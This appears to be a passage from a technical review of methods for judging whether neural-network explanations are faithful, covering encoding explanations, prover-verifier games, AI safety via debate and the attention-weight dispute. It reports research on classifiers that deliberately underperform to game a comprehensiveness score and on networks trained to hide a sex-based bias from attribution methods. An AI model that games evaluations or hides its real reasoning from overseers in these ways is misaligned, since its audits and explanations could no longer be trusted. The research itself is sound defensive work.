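EVAL-X detects meaningless codes like the single pixel, but it is worse at detecting a selector that is given the answer and picks genuine evidence to match. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built such a selector for film reviews. It highlights the words in a review that were most typical of the classifier's predicted label in the training data. The method uses nothing else about the classifier, so it can't reveal how the classifier reached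 its prediction.

EVAL-X was 83.7% accurate on these highlights with ten words per review and 92.4% accurate with 100 words, compared with 92.5% for the classifier. Hsia and colleagues counted a drop of more than 10% as detection, so the ten-word and 100-word highlights both went undetected. With one word, accuracy fell to 61.5%, which was enough for detection. But someone with access to the evaluator can avoid detection even with one word, by searching the review for any word that makes the evaluator give the desired answer.

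Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition of the problem in terms of conditional dependence. An explanation is "encoding" if the choice of features says something about the label beyond what their values say. With $S$ for the selected positions and $x_S$ for the values found there, this means

$$p(y \mid x_S,\ S \text{ was selected}) \ne p(y \mid x_S)$$

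In a hypothetical set of 100 films, each has a good or bad rating for acting, another for plot, a written review, and an overall verdict. In 40 cases both ratings are good and the verdict is positive, and in 40 both are bad and the verdict is negative. The other 20 films have one good and one bad rating, and the review decides the verdict. The verdict is positive for half of those with good acting and half of those with a good plot. An explanation that always shows only the two ratings lets a perfectly trained EVAL-X get 90 verdicts right.

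Another selector shows only one rating, chosen to agree with the verdict. A good rating for either acting or plot makes a positive verdict 90% likely, so EVAL-X gets all 100 right. This more selective explanation scores higher, although it omits both the contrary rating and the text that settled the 20 mixed cases. When this selector shows good acting, the verdict is certain to be positive, whereas good acting by itself makes a positive verdict 90% likely, and this difference is the encoding.

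A non-encoding explanation contains all the informative inputs that went into producing it, so a reader can take it at face value. Puli and colleagues prove that EVAL-X, ROAR and a third score, FRESH, don't reliably rank non-encoding explanations above encoding ones. They propose a score that does, STRIPE-X. They also used it on explanations that a large language model wrote for a sentiment task, and found encoding even though the prompt asked for explanations without it.

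The same concern applies to Liang and colleagues' explainer, which receives the network's answer before it selects ten words. Some of its 98.5% may come from choosing words that suit that answer. An adversary that argues for the opposite answer would have an incentive to present the omitted words.

### Weak adversaries and duplicate features

An adversary's failure is only as informative as the adversary is strong. For any model $q$ that predicts the answer from the unselected part,

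$$H(Y \mid R^c) \le \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(Y \mid R^c)\big]$$

so its loss can overstate the remaining uncertainty but can't understate it. For the selected part, the same inequality works in the analyst's favour: a low loss proves that the information is there. For the unselected part, a high loss may simply mean that the adversary is poor. Liang and colleagues' training uses this kind of bound for both parts, and the explainer can therefore succeed either by selecting the right features or by leaving information in a form that its adversary can't use.

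Suppose a network approves a loan if the incomes on the application and the payslip are both high or both low, with all four combinations equally common. An explanation shows only the postcode. A linear adversary trained on the two incomes can do no better than give every applicant a 50% chance of approval, because neither income alone predicts the decision. The explanation therefore appears to have left nothing out, even though a decision tree that splits on both incomes would predict every decision.

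Some tests have no separate adversary at all. "Comprehensiveness", one of the scores in the ERASER benchmark for language models, removes the explanation $\hat e$ from the text and measures how far the classifier's own confidence in its answer $\hat y$ falls:

$$f(\hat y \mid x) - f(\hat y \mid x \setminus \hat e)$$

Hsia and colleagues showed how a classifier can pass this test by underperforming when the explanation is removed. They added a detector that distinguishes complete film reviews, explanations alone, and reviews with the explanation removed. Complete reviews still get the original prediction. If the explanation is missing, the modified classifier assigns zero probability to the label it would otherwise have predicted. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for one explanation method and from 0.01 to 0.65 for randomly highlighted words.

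The detector has to recover the right label from the leftover words before it can rule that label out. The high scores therefore depended on those words revealing the label, although a high score is supposed to show that they don't. A newly trained adversary would have recovered the label as easily as the detector did.

A strong adversary has the opposite problem, because it can give a correct explanation a bad score when features are redundant. Suppose the first loan application had a fourth box for monthly repayments, which are above zero exactly when the applicant has an existing loan. The network would still use only the existing-loan box, and the explanation would still show it, but the adversary's accuracy would rise from 50% to 100%. The correct explanation would then get the same pair of scores as the code. Training a selector against this adversary would push the selector to show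 both boxes, although the repayments box has no effect on the network.

Yu and colleagues found something similar on AskUbuntu, a collection of technical questions in which the task is to find related ones. Even with the adversary, ranking the candidates from the words that the introspective selector left out worked about as well as ranking them from the words it selected, with a mean average precision of 48.4 against 48.6. They attribute this partly to the many informative words in each question and partly to training that may have stopped too early.

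EVAL-X doesn't penalise the correct loan explanation, because it doesn't use the omitted boxes. But it would give the same perfect score to an explanation that showed only the repayments. Telling the two apart requires running the network on altered applications. Changing only the existing-loan box reverses the decision, and changing only the repayments has no effect. But no real applicant ever submitted an application with a loan and no repayments, or repayments and no loan, so a trained network's response to one may be a poor guide to its ordinary decisions.

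## Games between provers and a verifier

An adversary can also select part of the input to push a classifier toward the wrong answer. If the classifier receives selections from both sides without being told which side made them, a private code between the classifier and the honest selector is a weakness, because the adversary can use the code too.

### Evidence for either class

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) sets up such a contest for classifying text. The method selects words that support any class the user names, including the wrong one, so that its explanations list the pros and cons of a decision.

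Each class has three players. For the class "positive", the factual generator selects words from positive reviews, and the counterfactual generator selects words from negative reviews. Both try to make their selection look as if it came from a positive review. The discriminator $d$ receives one selection and estimates the probability that it did. With $g^f$ and $g^c$ for the two generators, it minimises

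$$-P(\text{pos})\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log d(g^f(X)) \mid \text{pos}\big] - P(\text{neg})\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - d(g^c(X))\big) \mid \text{neg}\big]$$

Suppose 95% of both positive and negative reviews contain a comma, while "excellent" appears in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. If the factual generator selects commas, the counterfactual generator can select them just as often, and the discriminator learns nothing. If it selects "excellent" in 30% of positive reviews, the counterfactual generator can match this in only 5% of negative reviews. In general, if the factual generator selects word $i$ with probability $p_i$, the best response of the counterfactual generator is to select it with probability

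$$q_i = \min\{\,p_i,\ P(\text{word } i \text{ occurs} \mid \text{neg})\,\}$$

The factual generator therefore does best with words that are much more common in its own class. Chang and colleagues proved this assuming that words occur independently within each class, which is not true of real text.

On Amazon book reviews, 68.7% of the words the new method selected for the correct class fell in the matching list of pros or cons, compared with 55.1% for Lei's method. On beer reviews, the new method was more precise than Lei's for appearance (76.2% against 72.0%) but much less precise for aroma (50.3% against 70.5%). Chang and colleagues think the labelled aroma passages often mix praise and criticism, so a method that looks for one at a time will match them only partly.

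They also showed people the selected words alone and asked them to guess the sentiment and the topic. For reviews of hotel cleanliness, words selected for the wrong class led people to guess the wrong sentiment 69% of the time, though the words often came from comments on other topics. In one beer review, the words selected as evidence against the beer's appearance were "really light body like water", which described how the beer felt in the mouth.

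### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

In 2021, Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games, in which an untrusted prover supplies evidence and a trusted verifier decides what to conclude from it. Their single prover supplies evidence for a randomly chosen class, so with ten classes it supports the right one only a tenth of the time. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses two provers instead. Merlin and Arthur are named after the parties in a protocol from complexity theory, in which a powerful but untrusted Merlin tries to convince Arthur, whose computing power is limited.

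Merlin receives the whole input and selects a small part of it that should lead the classifier, Arthur, to the correct class. Morgana selects a part that should lead Arthur to a wrong class. Arthur receives one selection without knowing who made it, and either names a class or answers "don't know".

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the game with pictures of boats and islands, where sea and sky are equally common in both classes. Without Morgana, Merlin can show a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, and Arthur can learn this code. But if Morgana also plays, she can show the sky in a picture of a boat, and Arthur will answer "island". Arthur's best response is to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, which forces Merlin to show part of the boat or the island.

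Two error rates describe the result. With classes $l = \pm 1$ and $M$, $\hat M$ and $A$ for Merlin, Morgana and Arthur,

$$\varepsilon_c = \max_l\, P\big[A(M(x)) \ne l \mid l\big], \qquad \varepsilon_s = \max_l\, P\big[A(\hat M(x)) = -l \mid l\big]$$

Completeness is $1-\varepsilon_c$, the share of inputs that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's selections. Soundness is $1-\varepsilon_s$, the share on which Morgana fails to make Arthur output a wrong class. Each is taken from the class where it is lowest. An Arthur that always answers "don't know" has perfect soundness and zero completeness, so neither number is very informative alone.

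Duplicated evidence is less of a problem in this game than for a complement predictor. In the loan example with a repayments box, Merlin can show the existing-loan box alone. Morgana gains nothing by showing the repayments, because they point to the same answer. Since Arthur receives only the selected part, the selection can't leave out anything he used. However, like Yu and colleagues' method, the game doesn't explain a network that already exists.

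### From precision to information

Completeness and soundness describe Arthur's errors. Wäldchen and colleagues wanted to know whether the selected parts themselves are informative about the class. They measure this with precision. Take an input $y$ and the part $M(y)$ that Merlin selects from it, and find all inputs that contain the same part. The precision is the share of them that belong to the same class as $y$, averaged over all $y$:

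$$\text{Prec}(M) = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[P_x\big[c(x) = c(y) \mid M(y) \subseteq x\big]\Big]$$

where $c$ gives the true class. A patch of sea has a precision of 0.5 if equally many boats and islands come with it.

Precision gives a lower bound on mutual information. For a single selection whose precision is $p$, the remaining uncertainty about the class is $H_b(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. This function is concave, so the average uncertainty can't exceed its value at the average precision:

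$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[I(c(x);\, M(y) \subseteq x)\big] \ \ge\ H(c(x)) - H_b(\text{Prec}(M))$$

For two equally common classes, $H(c(x))$ is one bit. At a precision of 0.95, the selections give at least 0.71 bits of information about the class on average, and at 0.5 the bound is zero. A high average precision also limits the share of poor selections. If the average is 0.98, at least 80% of selections have a precision of 0.9 or more.

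For most data, precision can't be measured directly. A group of pixels large enough to indicate the class rarely appears in a second picture, so there are too few matches to count. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore use theorems to infer precision from Arthur's error rates, which can be measured on test data.

### Fish and fruit

The first theorem assumes that Arthur and Morgana play perfectly. For a given Merlin, let $\varepsilon_M$ be the share of inputs on which the best possible Arthur fails, either because Merlin doesn't convince Arthur of the right class or because Morgana can produce a wrong one:

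$$\varepsilon_M = \min_{A}\max_{\hat M}\ P\big[A(M(x)) \ne c(x)\ \text{ or }\ A(\hat M(x)) = -c(x)\big]$$

By the theorem, if we remove those failures, Merlin's selections have a precision of exactly 1 on the remaining inputs. To see why, suppose two of the remaining inputs, $y$ and $x$, belong to different classes, and $x$ contains the part that Merlin selects from $y$. Arthur names the class of $y$ when shown this part. Morgana could show him the same part of $x$, and he would assign $x$ to the wrong class. But then $x$ would be one of the failures we removed, which is a contradiction.

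Precision on the full data can be lower than $1-\varepsilon_M$, as Wäldchen and colleagues show by constructing a set of 14 pictures.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with one item | 6, each with a different fish | 6, each with a different fruit |
| Pictures with six items | 1, with all the fruits | 1, with all the fish |

Merlin shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, and Arthur answers accordingly. This fails for the picture of six fruits, where there is no fish to show, and for the picture of six fish. In the other 12 pictures, Morgana has only one item to show, and it leads Arthur to the correct class. The failure rate is therefore 2/14, or 1/7.

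Yet each individual fish appears in one picture of class A and one of class B. Every selection has a precision of 0.5, far below 6/7, so knowing that a picture contains a particular fish doesn't help determine its class. Fish in general do indicate class A, since six of the seven pictures with fish belong to it. But the fish are spread over six pictures in class A and all appear together in a single picture in class B, so Morgana can exploit them only there.

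Wäldchen and colleagues call this property of a dataset asymmetric feature correlation. For a set $F$ of input features, let $F^*$ be the inputs that contain at least one of them. The correlation is

$$\kappa = \max_{l}\ \max_{F}\ \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\max_{z \in F,\ z \subseteq y} \frac{P_{-l}\,[z \subseteq x \mid x \in F^*]}{P_{l}\,[z \subseteq x \mid x \in F^*]}\right]$$

where $P_l$ refers to inputs of class $l$, and $y$ is a random input from class $l$ that belongs to $F^*$. Let $F$ be the six fish. Among the class A pictures with fish, a given fish appears in one of six. In class B it appears in the only picture with fish. The ratio is $1/(1/6) = 6$, and no other choice gives a higher value, so $\kappa = 6$. The same code would also defeat a complement predictor on all but the two crowded pictures.

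### When the players are imperfect

A perfect Morgana has to try every possible selection. That is feasible for a form with 14 entries, where there are at most 3,432 ways to choose seven, but not for photographs. The second theorem therefore compares Morgana with Merlin. For each class $l$, the comparison covers only inputs that contain at least one of the input features with which Merlin convinces Arthur of $l$. It divides how often Morgana convinces Arthur of $l$ on such inputs from the other class by how often Merlin does so on those from class $l$. The relative success rate $\alpha$ is the lower of the two classes' ratios.

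The argument has three steps. First, Merlin convinces Arthur on at least $1-\varepsilon_c$ of class $l$, while Morgana succeeds on at most $\varepsilon_s$ of the other class. Taken together, Merlin's convincing features are therefore at most $\varepsilon_s/(\alpha(1-\varepsilon_c))$ times as common in the other class as in class $l$. Second, an individual feature may be less one-sided than the whole set, as each fish was, but on average by no more than a factor of $\kappa$. Third, with equally common classes, a feature that is $t$ times as common in the wrong class points to the wrong class with probability $t/(1+t)$. Adding the cases where Merlin fails, and allowing one class to be up to $B$ times as common as the other, gives

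$$\text{Prec}(M) \ \ge\ 1 - \varepsilon_c - \frac{r}{1 - \varepsilon_c + r/B}, \qquad \text{where } r = \frac{\kappa\,\varepsilon_s}{\alpha}$$

In the fish and fruit example, both error rates are 1/7, $\kappa$ is 6, and $\alpha$ and $B$ are 1. The lower bound on precision is 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36, and the true precision is 0.5. Leaving out $\kappa$ would give a bound of 0.71, which is wrong because it exceeds the true precision.

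The result depends heavily on $\kappa$ and $\alpha$, which nobody knows in practice. Suppose a good classifier has a completeness of 95% and a soundness of 98%, and the classes are equally common.

| $\kappa/\alpha$ | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 784 | 0.01 |

The last row is there because Wäldchen and colleagues can prove only that $\kappa$ is no larger than the number of features in one input. If Merlin selects patches of a fixed shape from a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, this number is roughly 784. If any set of pixels counts as a feature, it is astronomically large. They argue, plausibly but without proof, that the effective values in practice are probably much smaller, because Merlin would have to find a suitable set of features during training and the code would also have to work on new data.

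$\alpha$ can also be very low without anyone noticing. In another of their examples, each picture in one class has a few non-zero pixels that add up to a fixed total, and a counterpart in the other class has the same pixels hidden among many others. Merlin can easily show the few pixels, and Arthur checks their sum. Morgana would need to find the right pixels in the crowded picture, which is a version of the subset-sum problem and has no known fast general solution. Soundness is high only because this search is computationally difficult. Arthur can be right every time, even though the pixels Merlin shows for the first class are equally common in both classes.

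### Digits and a biased employer

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the bound on pairs of handwritten digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. For small selections of pixels, they could estimate precision directly by searching for other pictures with the same pixels. One selection from a 4 recurred in 13 pictures, all of them 4s. The provers were either trained networks or optimisers that searched each picture separately. A hybrid paired a network as Merlin with an optimiser as Morgana.

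Assuming moderate values of $\kappa$ and $\alpha$, the calculated bound stayed below the estimated precision throughout. It was close for large selections but dropped sharply for very small ones, where Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits. The hybrid version's bound was too pessimistic because Merlin had to generalise from the training pictures, while Morgana could search each test picture for weaknesses. These results are consistent with a small $\kappa$ for digits, but they provide little evidence about richer data, where the bound cannot be compared with measured precision.

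Merlin's objective refers to the correct class, so an optimiser used as Merlin must be given that class before it can select pixels. Its completeness therefore measures how well a few pixels can support a known answer, not the accuracy that Merlin and Arthur would reach on a new, unlabelled picture.

With five digits, they measured how far Merlin and Arthur cheat. If Arthur makes few errors although the selected pixels are uninformative, the rest of the information must come from Merlin's choice of pixels. For an error rate $P_e$ and $|C|$ classes, this hidden information is at least

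$$I_{\text{coop}} = \max\big(0,\ H(c(x) \mid z \subseteq x) - H_b(P_e) - P_e\log_2(|C|-1)\big)$$

where $z$ is the selected part. If the pixels reveal nothing about which of five digits a picture shows, the first term is 2.32 bits. An error rate of 5% then implies that at least 1.94 bits come from a code. When Merlin and Arthur trained without Morgana, the error rate stayed low for small selections while the pixels became less informative. With Morgana, $I_{\text{coop}}$ fell to zero and the error rate rose, as it should if there isn't enough honest evidence in a few pixels.

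Another experiment simulates an employer who hires only men and wants to hide it. The data come from the UCI Census Income dataset, with the entries for marital status and relationship removed. Arthur learns to accept men and reject women. Merlin may show one entry per applicant, and a penalty $\beta$ discourages him from showing the entry for sex.

| Morgana in training | Penalty $\beta$ | What happens |
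|---|---|---|
| No | 3.5 | Merlin shows education for men and working hours for women, and Arthur still discriminates |
| Yes | 3.5 | Merlin shows the entry for sex despite the penalty |
| Yes | 10 | Merlin hides sex, and accuracy drops to 45%, about chance |

In the first row, an inspector would see reasons that look harmless. Adding Morgana makes the code unusable, so the employer must either reveal the criterion or stop using it. For comparison, Wäldchen and colleagues trained ordinary networks to discriminate by sex while keeping the attribution for the sex entry low under each of six common explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. For every method, they obtained a network that was over 98% accurate and whose explanation did not strongly highlight sex. A network without access to that entry was only 75% accurate.

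The protection doesn't extend to entries that correlate with sex. With marital status and relationship restored, Merlin hid sex and mostly showed "relationship" instead, and Arthur was right in 71% of cases. This agrees with the theory, because the relationship entry, which can be "husband" or "wife", is informative. Someone still has to decide whether an employer may use it. Similarly, if nearly all photographs of boats in a collection show water, water is an informative feature there, and Merlin has no reason to avoid it.

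Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require commercial classifiers to have high completeness and soundness, and an auditor could test them with a separate Morgana. A weak Morgana could let a bad classifier pass the audit, just as a weak complement predictor can make a bad explanation look complete. The theorems cover only two-class problems in which every input has a single correct answer. Training with five digits works, but the bound doesn't directly apply to it.

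### Playing over concepts

The pixel version of the game has trouble with larger pictures, and a scatter of pixels is hard to interpret even if it is informative. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, therefore move the game to an internal representation. A frozen, pretrained network first converts each picture into a list of concept values $\mathbf{c} = g(x)$. Merlin and Morgana each select $m$ of these concepts, and Arthur receives only the selected values:

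$$S = M(\mathbf{c}) \odot \mathbf{c}, \qquad \hat S = \hat M(\mathbf{c}) \odot \mathbf{c}$$

For photographs, the concept values are scores from CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, for how well the picture matches each of 10,000 words or phrases. Merlin selects 32 of them. For CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, the concepts describe the objects, and Merlin selects 12. Merlin is a network that receives only the concept values at test time, so completeness is now accuracy on new pictures.

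The table compares the concept game with the pixel game and with two classifiers that use concepts without a game, one linear and the other a more flexible network. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and ImageNet has 1,000. COCOLogic, another collection of photographs, defines its classes by logical rules about what a picture contains.

| Dataset | Pixel game: completeness | Linear, no game | Flexible, no game | Concept game: completeness | Concept game: soundness |
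|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 96.6% | 95.4% | 98.1% | 98.9% | 100% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 97.6% | 89.1% | 97.8% | 97.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.3% | 75.4% | 79.3% | 83.3% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | 35.1% | 68.6% | 69.0% | 67.0% | 99.94% |
| COCOLogic | 42.6% | 58.8% | 70.1% | 75.4% | 97.9% |

The improvement over pixels is very large for photographs. The soundness figures are less impressive than they look, because a cautious Arthur can reach high soundness easily, and even the failed pixel game on ImageNet reached 99.65%.

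The comparison with the other concept classifiers is also less clear than it appears in the table. On photographs, those classifiers received a reduced list with only a few non-zero concepts per picture, while the game started from the full list. Some of the game's advantage on CIFAR-100 and COCOLogic may therefore come from the richer input. On CLEVR-Hans, where all three used the same concepts, the game scored less than one point higher than the flexible classifier. This is still a good result, because Arthur used only 12 concepts and lost no accuracy.

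Turan and colleagues also tested whether the game discourages shortcuts. In one version of CLEVR-Hans, an irrelevant property such as the colour grey is correlated with a class in the training pictures but not in the test pictures. When 5% of the training pictures were free of the shortcut, the concept game reached 98.9% test accuracy on three classes, compared with 96.1% for the flexible classifier. With no such pictures, the game did slightly worse on three classes (94.2% against 95.0%) and better on seven (92.2% against 90.7%). Morgana can't expose a shortcut that holds throughout the training data, because showing it never leads Arthur to a wrong class.

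The information bound applies to concepts only one class at a time, for the question of whether a picture belongs to class $k$ or to any other. It doesn't directly bound the information about the choice among all the classes, and it becomes very weak when there are many. With 1,000 equally common classes, a selection with no information has a precision of 99.8% on this question, because two random pictures are nearly always both outside class $k$. The bound guarantees some information only if precision exceeds 99.9%. But the theorem can't guarantee a precision above the completeness for that class, and overall completeness on ImageNet was 67%, so the bound doesn't guarantee any information for a typical ImageNet class.

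The guarantee is more useful for CLEVR-Hans3. If the soundness error is really zero, the term with $\kappa$ disappears and the guaranteed precision equals the completeness, about 0.99. With three equally common classes, the selected concepts would carry at least 0.83 of the 0.92 bits needed to determine whether a picture belongs to a given class. This assumes that Morgana was strong enough to find any weakness that Merlin could have exploited. The only evidence Turan and colleagues offer for this is that the two provers have identical architectures.

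Turan and colleagues state that $\kappa$ can't exceed the number of active concepts per picture. This would follow if Merlin showed a single concept, but he shows 32 together. A list of 10,000 concepts contains more than $10^{92}$ sets of that size, so the general limit on $\kappa$ is useless here. Precision can't be measured for photographs, because two pictures almost never share exactly the same 32 values. Turan and colleagues therefore treat the theory as motivation and do not calculate the bound in their experiments.

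The explanations are easier to read than pixel masks. For one class in CLEVR-Hans3, the selected concepts matched the rule that defines that class, a small cube together with a small metal sphere. But an explanation with 32 concepts is long, and Arthur is a neural network that can combine them in complicated ways. The selection shows which concepts Arthur had available, but not how they led to the answer. The selection also depends on CLIP's scores, so a concept called "mug" may stand for something other than what a reader expects.

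### Debate

Arthur judges each selection separately, whereas the judge in a debate receives the evidence from both sides together. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose answers they cannot check unaided. Two agents each give an answer, then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

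One of their examples shows why a weak judge may be enough. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a trillion, and must also give the number for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 40 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. In general, if both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to fast computations could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

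Irving and colleagues tried a simple version of debate with handwritten digits, where each statement is a single pixel and the judge is a classifier that sees only a few of them. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents can't lie about a pixel's value, so a dishonest one can mislead only by its choice of pixels. As a measure of explanation, though, the judge's accuracy has the same weakness as the accuracy of a predictor working with a friendly selector.

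Wäldchen and colleagues constructed a case in which debate succeeds with uninformative input features. A simplified version needs four cards, each with two numbers.

| Card | Class |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 | A |
| 2, 3 | B |
| 3, 4 | A |
| 4, 1 | B |

Every number appears on one card of each class, so no single number indicates the class. Merlin always shows the first number on the card. If Morgana shows the same number, the judge answers with the class of the card that begins with it. If she shows the other number, the two numbers together identify the card, so the judge is right in either case.

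The same code fails if Arthur has to judge each number alone. For the card with 1 and 2, Morgana shows the 2, and Arthur answers B. Morgana can do this for every card, so soundness is zero. When Morgana repeats Merlin's number in a debate, the judge sees only an uninformative number and is still right because of the code. This problem remains even if a debate counts as a whole, on the grounds that the two numbers together are informative. A guarantee for debate would therefore need restrictions on the judge's strategy or on the data.

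*Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) uses debate to explain an existing classifier. The arguments are features from the classifier's hidden layers, and two agents take turns adding them for or against the predicted class. The exchange is "free" because the agents needn't agree on what an argument supports. In the paper's example, one agent mentions pineapple as a reason to avoid a pizzeria, and the other takes it as a reason to go. A debate that starts in disagreement is resolved if both agents end up on the same side.

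Kori and colleagues score the debates by consensus and persuasion rate, and separately by faithfulness to the classifier. They report that the debates did well on the first two and were more faithful than conventional explanations for two kinds of classifier on two datasets. The separate test of faithfulness matters because two agents can agree for reasons that the classifier never used. The debates also depend on a surrogate of the classifier, so the surrogate's fidelity limits their reliability.

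Irving and colleagues wanted debates in ordinary language, but the dialogue systems of 2018 could not sustain them. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues used a related game to make language models' written solutions more legible, so that small verifier models and people with limited time could check them. The same year, Amit and colleagues introduced models that prove the correctness of their own outputs through an interactive proof. Both methods check whether an answer is right, so passing them is no evidence of faithfulness.

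## Testing a measure on rival and random networks

When no correct explanation is known, researchers can still test a measure on two special cases. Networks that behave alike should not receive unrelated explanations, and a network that has learned nothing should score low. Several popular measures have failed one of these tests, although it isn't always clear that a flaw in the measure was the cause.

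### The dispute over attention

Attention weights became a test case in 2019. In the classifiers concerned, a recurrent network reads a text and produces a list of activations $h_t$ for each word. An attention layer gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, with all the weights adding up to one, and the prediction depends on the weighted average:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat y = \sigma(\theta \cdot h_\alpha)$$

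Here $\theta$ is a list of trained weights, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Researchers often coloured the words by their attention weights and presented the result as the reason for the prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the weights and a gradient-based measure averaged 0.37. On posts about hockey and baseball, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both tasks. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent layer lowers the correlation by mixing information from other words into each $h_t$.

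They also argued that very different weights should produce a different prediction. For each text, they kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for the weights furthest from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. They measured the distance by Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which runs from 0 to about 0.69, and often got close to the maximum. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the altered ones highlighted "was", while the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Hospital records of diabetes patients were an exception, probably because a few telltale words decide the prediction.

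Such alternatives exist because the output depends on the weights only through the total $\sum_t \alpha_t(\theta \cdot h_t)$, which different weights can produce. Suppose three words have values of 3, 3 and 0 for $\theta \cdot h_t$. Weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give a total of 2.85, and so do weights of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, although the JSD between the two sets of weights is 0.46.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) made a similar objection in *Attention is not not Explanation*. Film reviews in these data average 179 words, so about 179 weights combine into one number for a typical review. Jain and Wallace had also chosen the altered weights separately for each text, whereas a real network computes its weights with a component trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had not shown that any network would produce the altered weights.

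### A trained rival

Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained one. Their adversarial model $a$ has the same architecture as the base model $b$. It learns to give the same predictions while moving its attention as far away as it can, by minimising for each text

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD is the total variation distance, which for two classes is the difference in predicted probability. KL is a divergence between the two sets of attention weights, and a larger $\lambda$ rewards the model more for moving its attention. Varying $\lambda$ gives a curve of prediction change against attention change. If predictions barely change until the attention is far from the original, the weights are easy to manipulate. The table shows points on two of these curves. F1 measures accuracy between 0 and 1 and accounts for both missed cases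 and false alarms.

| Task | $\lambda$ | Attention change (JSD) | Prediction change (TVD) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.906 |
| Film reviews | 0.0008 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.906 |
| Film reviews | 0.001 | 0.615 | 0.022 | 0.905 |
| Film reviews | 0.005 | 0.691 | 0.038 | 0.888 |
| Diabetes | 0 | 0.098 | 0.012 | 0.779 |
| Diabetes | 0.0002 | 0.409 | 0.015 | 0.775 |
| Diabetes | 0.001 | 0.646 | 0.051 | 0.690 |
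| Diabetes | 0.005 | 0.693 | 0.067 | 0.645 |

On film reviews, the rival's attention differs from the original model's by most of the maximum possible amount, with no real loss of accuracy. Attention is still useful on this dataset, since a model forced to give every word the same weight reached only 0.879. On two news datasets, equal weights did almost as well as trained ones, so Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped those datasets from the comparison. On the diabetes records, large changes in attention hurt performance. Most of the curves had the shape that supports Jain and Wallace, but the trained rivals' predictions changed much more than the text-by-text search had suggested was necessary.

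Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the base model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the rival's. They infer that the trained weights contain meaningful information about which words matter, which seems right for the base model. The low score is weaker evidence about the rival, because training pushed its weights away from those words. The rival's recurrent layer could also have carried the words' content to other positions, where the simple network couldn't use it.

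Jain and Wallace concluded that attention's ability to explain predictions is "at best, questionable", especially in complex networks. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false. They agreed that their results should worry anyone who wants attention to provide the one faithful explanation, but thought it could still provide a plausible one.

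The disagreement is over the "model assumption" that Jacovi and Goldberg described, that equal predictions imply equal reasoning. If the rival has moved the content of "waste" to the activations for "was", each network's attention weights may correctly describe its own computation. The rival discredits attention as an explanation only if both networks reach their answers in the same way, which nobody checked. It does show that accurate predictions alone don't determine a unique set of attention weights.

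Later work found limits to the method. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reported that rivals had to change their predictions more when the base model had also learned to fill in missing words. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) found that the training failed to produce rivals with different weights for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. All of these results come from small classifiers with a single attention layer, so the numbers don't carry over to current language models.

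### Pictures of what a unit detects

The comparison can also be between units instead of whole networks. Feature visualisation starts from random noise and adjusts the picture until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. If the result looks like feathers, the researcher concludes that the unit detects feathers. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualisation method unreliable if one can change a unit's picture without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data. Their formal definition describes the reverse failure, in which units that behave differently have the same picture:

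$$\exists\, u, v:\quad m(u) = m(v) \ \text{ and }\ u \not\sim v$$

where $m(u)$ is the picture for unit $u$, and $u \sim v$ means that the two units behave the same. Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with control over a network can deliberately make its explanations misleading while its ordinary behaviour stays almost the same.

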